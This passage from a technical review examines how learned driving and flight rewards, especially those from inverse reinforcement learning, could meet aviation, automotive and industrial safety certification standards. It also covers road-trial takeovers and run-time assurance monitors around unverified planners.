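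The scenes also differ, because Motional's engineers picked simulated ones that had been hard for its cars, while the road miles include long stretches of ordinary driving. The simulated collision rates are therefore not estimates of the rate on the road, and converting one into the other requires knowing how often each kind of scene occurs. The researchers conclude that road tests should begin early and that simulation should serve to narrow down the candidate planners.

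### What a takeover measures

A good safety driver prevents collisions in a road trial, however bad the planner is. Evaluators can count takeovers instead of collisions, but takeovers depend on the driver's judgement. A driver who knows which planner is in control and expects trouble from it may intervene sooner.

Engineers can check a takeover by simulating what would have happened without it. *TreeIRL* reports that a substantial number of its takeovers would not have ended in a collision. By contrast, Heim and colleagues' simulations of takeovers on a private track confirmed that the planner would have hit the vehicle ahead. These results depend on assumptions about how the other vehicles would have moved.

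Counting takeovers can also miss violations. In the realistic simulator, TreeIRL came within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead an average of 0.19 times per scene, slightly more often than the tree search alone. On the road, an approach this close is counted only if it worries the driver enough to take over. If the hard limit is a minimum distance, the car's distance measurements are better evidence than takeovers.

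The same problem affects any method that learns from driver takeovers. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected 11,162 takeovers from cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation and lane changes accounted for more than two thirds of the raw records, and obstacle avoidance for 22%. Some drivers took over unnecessarily. Others took over too late, so copying their corrections could teach a planner to react late.

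Ren, Zeng and colleagues therefore trained a path-scoring network much like DriveIRL's. They penalised the recorded paths that led up to a takeover, and generated alternatives in which the driver's correction began up to 2.5 seconds earlier. They then retrained the driving model on the alternatives that scored clearly better. In 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real takeovers, this raised the success rate from 70.9% to 81.6%. Training the model to copy the drivers directly raised it to 75.3%. The improved model still failed in 108 scenes, and the comparison included no new road tests.

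### Other trials on vehicles

*DriveZero* (2026) describes a planner trained by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, using recorded drives only for the starting scenes and goals. Its developers have installed it on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded urban road, so *TreeIRL*'s results should not be taken to show that a planner needs human demonstrations to cope with city traffic. *DriveZero*'s approach avoids the ambiguity of inferring a reward from behaviour, but the reward then has to come from another source, usually an engineer.

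Learned rewards have also guided robots off-road. In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) divide the ground around a robot into cells 40 cm wide and give each a cost and a maximum speed. They learn the costs with a neural network trained by maximum-entropy IRL. The network also fills in parts of the map that the sensors cannot see, and it estimates how uncertain its costs are.

The planner applies an almost infinite penalty to any path that exceeds a cell's maximum speed, so the speed limit acts as a hard constraint. But the network learns to estimate that limit from how fast the expert drove. If the estimate for a rough patch is too high, the planner will drive too fast there while staying within the limit.

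In tests on real hardware, filling in the map and allowing for uncertainty made driving 5% faster and reduced navigation errors by 80%, but did not eliminate them.

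## What certification standards require of a learned reward

A certification authority would want to see much more than a few hundred miles of road trials. Standards for safety-critical software require developers to write down each safety limit, show how the software meets it, and control every later change. Aviation has no published standard for doing this with a machine-learned function. The closest draft excludes functions whose failure would be most dangerous and leaves reinforcement learning for a later edition. Standards for cars and industrial equipment leave more room for machine learning, but they too start from safety limits stated separately from the training data.

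### Hazards and assurance levels

Certification of an aircraft system starts with a hazard analysis. Under ARP4754B, the main guideline for developing such systems, engineers list each function, the ways it can fail, and the effect of each failure on the aircraft and the people aboard. A collision-avoidance function might act too late, for example, or swerve when nothing is there. The worst effect determines the function's assurance level. That level determines how thoroughly developers must check its software under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. For large passenger aircraft, the scale is:

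| Worst effect of a failure | Highest average rate per flight hour | Level | Code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (usually many deaths) | 10⁻⁹ | A | Every statement, decision and condition |
| Hazardous (serious or fatal injuries to a few people) | 10⁻⁷ | B | Every statement and decision |
| Major (possible injuries, much more work for the crew) | 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
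| Minor (slightly more work for the crew) | 10⁻³ | D | No requirement |

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest target. By the rule of three, establishing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying without a break would need about 342 years, and a change to the software would restart the count.

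Developers calculate failure rates for hardware, such as a sensor that wears out, but they don't try to measure how often software fails. They rely on a disciplined process to keep errors out of it. DO-178C does not allow them to convert an assurance level into a failure rate, so "level A" describes the rigour of that process, not a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

### From a requirement to a line of code

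The process depends on traceability. Engineers break down each system requirement, such as "brake fully when the gap is shorter than the stopping distance", into more detailed software requirements and write code for each. They record the links so that an auditor can find the code for every requirement and the requirement behind every piece of code.

The tests come from the requirements. Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. Suppose a program brakes if

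obstacle detected AND (gap too short OR closing speed too high)

One test that makes the car brake executes every statement. Decision coverage requires a second test, in which the car does not brake. Level A also requires modified condition/decision coverage, which takes at least four tests to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. If the tests leave some code unexecuted, the engineers must determine whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

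Code coverage is almost useless for checking a learned reward. A weighted sum of features has no branches, so a single test runs all of its code without showing whether any weight is right. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) makes the same point about neural networks, where one test case can achieve 100% coverage.

### Proof in place of some tests

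DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal proof, including model checking. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. Developers must justify every assumption behind the proof. They must still run some tests on the real hardware, because a proof about source code does not cover the processor. Where proofs replace tests, developers must show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended.

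This makes DO-333 the closest match in conventional avionics to the strongest evidence about learned controllers. An exhaustive check of a policy or a solver's proof that a barrier function is valid fits the standard, but a barrier that a network was only trained to satisfy does not. For Zhou and Li's checks of the cart-pole and mountain-car policies, a developer would have to justify the transition probabilities, which were estimated from samples.

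A proof also needs a requirement that is separate from the learned reward. If the reward were its own requirement, any policy that maximised it would be correct by definition.

### The gap that machine learning opens

In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart, set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. The committee's first publication, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE AIR6988, 2021), compares existing standards with the way engineers develop machine learning and outlines what a new standard would need.

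Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and avionics makers, summarise its concerns. Existing standards assume that people write the requirements and design the software to meet them. In machine learning, the data determine much of the model's behaviour, so a gap in the data can have the same effect as a missing requirement. Engineers cannot link an individual weight to a requirement or easily explain what it does. Conventional tests are also worse at revealing unintended behaviour in these models, and the ordinary software around a model has to account for the model's statistical errors.

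The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning similarly rules out relying on traditional design assurance for such systems.

### What the draft standard would require

The committee's answer is a draft standard with two names, ED-324 at EUROCAE and ARP6983 at SAE. It applies to a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need. The development process that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe has six parts:

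1. Write requirements for the constituent, derived from those of the whole system.
2. Set quality criteria for the data, then collect, prepare and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. Build and train the model.
4. Confirm that the requirements are correct and complete.
5. Verify that the datasets, the data processing and the trained model meet the requirements.
6. Implement the model under the existing software and hardware standards, and show that it still performs as it did after training.

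The last part is easy to underestimate for a reward, because a planner ranks paths by score and a tiny error can change which path ranks first. Suppose two paths score 0.501 and 0.500, and the onboard computer stores scores between −1 and 1 in 8 bits. The possible stored values are 0.0078 apart, so both scores round to the same value, and the choice of path depends on how the planner breaks ties.

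SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft standard, equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds within an accepted level of error. This suits a function that estimates something, such as the best cruising altitude. A hard constraint has no accepted level of error, so another part of the system would have to enforce it.

The same presentation gave June 2026 as the target for publication. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. The target has since moved to 31 December 2026, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page, which lists the standard as a draft. The supporting material and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

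### Whether the draft covers learned rewards

The first edition covers only models that developers train offline by supervised learning and do not update in service, and it goes no higher than level C. SAE International and EUROCAE leave reinforcement learning for a second edition, and EUROCAE plans a separate report on the gaps in reinforcement learning by June 2027.

The committee's description of the scope does not mention inverse reinforcement learning, so whether the first edition covers it probably depends on the method. DriveIRL's network learns to pick the expert's choice from a list of generated paths, which closely resembles supervised classification. Abbeel and Ng's method computes a new optimal policy in every round, and adversarial methods train a policy by reinforcement learning along with the reward. Both kinds of method are much harder to fit into the first edition, and so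 is any policy trained by reinforcement learning on a finished reward.

An engineer verifies a supervised model by comparing its outputs with known correct ones. Nobody knows the correct reward for a traffic scene, so even a method that fits a learned reward in principle lacks this reference. The engineer can count how often the reward ranks the expert's path first, but this measures imitation, and Gross's taxi study showed that close imitation does not imply safety.

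The cap at level C is a bigger obstacle, because a hazard analysis would class a collision that could kill people as hazardous or catastrophic, which calls for level B or A. The draft could therefore cover a learned reward used to choose between comfortable routes, but not one that was the only means of keeping an aircraft away from others.

### Where the European and US regulators stand

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance ahead of binding rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its 2024 concept paper requires applicants to test a model on independent data, give quantified bounds on how well it generalises, and show that transferring it to the aircraft's computer has not degraded it. If applicants change that computer, they must reassess which evidence still holds. EASA planned to accept only offline supervised learning at first, and no learned components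 at assurance level A or B.

In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the paper that widens its scope to include reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. Comments were due by 12 August. This is the first EASA guidance to address systems like a self-directed planner, but it is still a proposal.

The binding rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

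The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Its best-known case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed in writing what evidence would show compliance. The function is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins could also compare the network with the existing algorithm it replaces, which needed too much computing power, whereas an IRL reward has no such reference.

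Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about ED-324's emphasis on the development process and wants more evidence about the finished model. The agency has told industry to set requirements for six characteristics: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and data completeness. An engineer could measure sensitivity for almost any learned reward by perturbing its inputs. Precision is harder to measure because the FAA defines it as agreement with the expected output in the data, and demonstrations contain no expected reward values.

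The FAA has not yet turned these ideas into general policy, and its *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts as of 28 September 2026.

### Cars and the limits of "working as designed"

ISO 26262, the oldest of the main standards for cars, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily those involved could avoid the harm. Together, the ratings determine an integrity level from A (lowest) to D (highest), the reverse of the order used in aviation. Failing to brake for a pedestrian in a city, in a car with no driver to step in, gets the worst rating on all three and is therefore level D.

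ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system's specification or performance is inadequate for the situation, even if every component works as designed. A car whose reward slightly favours a dangerous path can pose this kind of hazard. Developers look for conditions that could trigger harm, such as ice or an abrupt cut-in, and reduce the risk until it meets an acceptance criterion they have justified. They also have to look for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. The standard describes the problem with learned rewards well, but meeting the criterion shows only that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that the car never breaks a limit.

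ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, specify the datasets, build an argument that the component is safe enough, and keep monitoring it after release. The standard has no special procedure for rewards learned from demonstrations.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, which the developer assembles from claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. The standard does not prescribe a technology or a failure rate. A developer using IRL could therefore follow it, but would have to defend each assumption about the demonstrators. The developer also has to choose measurements that would reveal a false assumption after release, such as how often a safety filter intervenes.

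AMLAS, a related method from the University of York, guides developers in building a safety argument for a machine learning component. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. The paper notes that maximising expected return does not by itself account for the safety of the decisions along the way.

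### Rules on automated driving

Some vehicle regulations contain exactly the kind of limit that demonstrations fail to provide. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, requires the car to avoid a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in whenever the time to collision is longer than

v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle. At 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. Braking at 6 m/s² uses 8.3 m of that, and the remaining 3.5 m allows for delay. The rule applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

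This requirement is hard but conditional. The car must avoid every collision that a stated amount of braking would prevent, but it is not required to avoid others. An engineer can put the formula into a safety filter or use it to label unsafe states for a model checker, without using the learned reward.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable safety risks, and suggests a criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. That is 100 times less strict than the aviation target for catastrophic failures, but showing by testing alone that a vehicle meets it would still take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years for one vehicle running continuously. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Recordings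 of ordinary traffic are a poor match for that standard because they include careless drivers.

### Industrial control

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 developed, covers safety systems in factories and process plants. It has four safety integrity levels. At the highest, the allowed rate of dangerous failures for a continuously operating safety function is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour. At every level except the lowest, the 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults. This advice covers only that use of AI, and the edition gives no method for assuring a learned controller.

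The standard offers a way to avoid that problem by distinguishing the system that runs the equipment from the one that keeps it safe. Developers may not claim that the running system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours unless it was developed to a safety standard. A separate safety system has to provide any further risk reduction. If the operator tolerates one accident in a billion hours, and the learned controller creates one dangerous situation every 100,000 hours, the safety system may fail in at most one in 10,000 of those situations.

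### What an IRL pipeline can supply

These standards differ in vocabulary and strictness, but they share many requirements. The table compares six of these with what a developer using IRL could provide.

| Demand | What the developer can supply | The assumption that stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement stated independently | A written list of forbidden states, or a formula such as the UN cut-in rule | That the demonstrators' behaviour reveals the limit and how much it matters |
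| Traceability | Named features, weights, and a record of the demonstrations behind each version | That only one reward explains the demonstrations |
| Complete data | Logs that show which speeds, gaps, road types and weather the demonstrations cover | That safe demonstrations teach enough about danger |
| Verified behaviour | Model checking, a proven barrier or a statistical bound for a fixed policy | For a claim about the reward alone, that demonstrators choose as the method assumes |
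| A defined operating domain | A description of the vehicle, roads and conditions in the demonstrations | That the reward keeps its meaning when the dynamics change |
| Control of changes | Fixed versions of the reward, planner and vehicle software, retested after each change | That a new planner or vehicle can reuse the old reward |

The first demand is the easiest to meet, provided the engineer doesn't derive the requirement from the demonstrations. The hardest to meet is the demand for complete data. The FAA wants the data to cover the whole range of valid inputs, but careful drivers avoid the situations that matter most for a ban on collisions. A developer can fill some of the gap with simulated or generated runs, but these are not demonstrations, and someone else has to decide which are unsafe.

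Traceability is only partly achievable. With a linear reward, an auditor can find the weight on "distance to the vehicle ahead" and confirm that its sign is right. But the auditor cannot trace the weight's size to any requirement, because other weights would fit the demonstrations equally well. EASA's guidance relies more on the operating domain. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposed third issue, reports that EASA calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability, meaning that engineers show that an output arose within conditions the system was built for instead of linking it to a rule. For IRL, the proxy's reliability depends on how closely the demonstrations match those conditions.

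An update to any part of the pipeline can alter the behaviour, so changes need particular care. The FAA distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting. It warns that adaptation can weaken a system's original safety, as Military & Aerospace Electronics reports in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. A reward that engineers retrain offline on driver takeovers is still a learned system, but each new version needs its own evidence.

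EASA considers that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. By analogy, a developer might reduce the certification burden by treating the whole IRL algorithm as an untrusted tool and checking each policy it proposes. Zhou and Li's counterexample-guided method gets its guarantee this way.

### A verified monitor around an unverified planner

Run-time assurance goes further and leaves even the policy unverified. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, describes a system in which a complex function, such as a planner with a learned reward, controls the vehicle in normal conditions. A simpler monitor, developed to a high standard, checks whether the vehicle is about to leave a safe region. If it is, a switch transfers control to a recovery function that is also verified. DriveIRL's filter follows the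 same principle, but it rejects unsafe paths before the planner chooses one.

For the car approaching a wall, the recovery function could be full braking. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, and the sensor may overstate the distance by 2 m. At 20 m/s, the car can travel 8 m before the brakes act and then needs 33.3 m to stop. Adding 2 m for sensor error, the monitor must switch to braking when the measured distance falls to 43.3 m. This calculation is short and has no learned components, and an engineer can trace it, test it and prove it correct.

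There is a good case that a runtime monitor makes certifying the reward unnecessary, because the car brakes in time whatever the planner commands. The proof does not depend on how many rewards explain the demonstrations, whether the drivers were optimal, or whether the network penalizes collisions enough. Engineers can therefore retrain the reward without repeating the proof, as long as the monitor and the vehicle stay the same. Yun, Li and Azizan's quadrotor policy, for example, was safe only with its projection layer.

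The idea also fits how engineers already work. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* quotes an industry view that developers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. ISO 26262 lets developers split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent components. One component must then meet all the integrity requirements, and the other needs only ordinary quality management. The monitor could be the component that meets the integrity requirements, and the learned planner could be the other.

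### What the monitor still has to get right

The argument moves the burden of proof to the monitor, which needs a correct constraint. On a wet road that allows braking of only 3 m/s², a car whose monitor switches at 43.3 m hits the wall at 13.7 m/s, even with a perfect distance reading. The correct threshold is 76.7 m, so the monitor needs either the road's actual grip as an input or a worst-case value. The monitor also protects only against the hazards it checks. DriveIRL's filter, for example, had no rule about red lights.

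Learning the monitor's constraint from demonstrations would bring back the problems the monitor was supposed to remove. Engineers therefore have to take the constraint from physics, regulation or explicit analysis, or infer it with one of the few methods that have a proof whose assumptions they can verify.

Sensing is often harder to verify than the braking calculation. If the planner and the monitor use the same camera and it misses a pedestrian, both fail. Adding a separate radar helps, but someone must still show that the two sensors don't tend to miss the same things. The monitor's logic may qualify for level A even though its input comes from a neural network that nobody can certify to that level.

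The recovery function must also be available whenever the monitor needs it. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing may create a new hazard. A drone cannot save charge by stopping in the air. If the nearest landing site is 3 km away, a drone flying at 15 m/s reaches it in 200 seconds in still air but needs 300 seconds against a 5 m/s headwind. If the monitor turns the drone back when 240 seconds of charge remain, the drone will fall 600 m short in that headwind. The definition of the safe region must therefore account for wind and landing sites as well as charge.

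The quality of the reward still matters because it affects how often the monitor must intervene. If a planner creates one dangerous situation an hour, the monitor may fail in at most one in ten million such situations to meet the European Union's suggested rate for deaths, assuming each failure kills one person. If the planner creates one only every 1,000 hours, the monitor may fail in up to one in 10,000. A planner that maximises progress may also spend much of its time at the edge of the region the monitor permits, where small errors in the monitor's model or sensors have the most effect.

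Regulators have not accepted run-time assurance as sufficient on its own. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, lists it as one way to reduce risk but still recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, neither EASA nor the FAA relaxes its demands on a learned component merely because the component is a small part of a larger system.

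Under ARP4754B, if a catastrophe requires two independent functions to fail together, engineers may assign level A to one and a lower level to the other, but not below level C. A planner checked by a level A monitor would therefore still need level C evidence, the highest level that the first edition of ED-324 covers.
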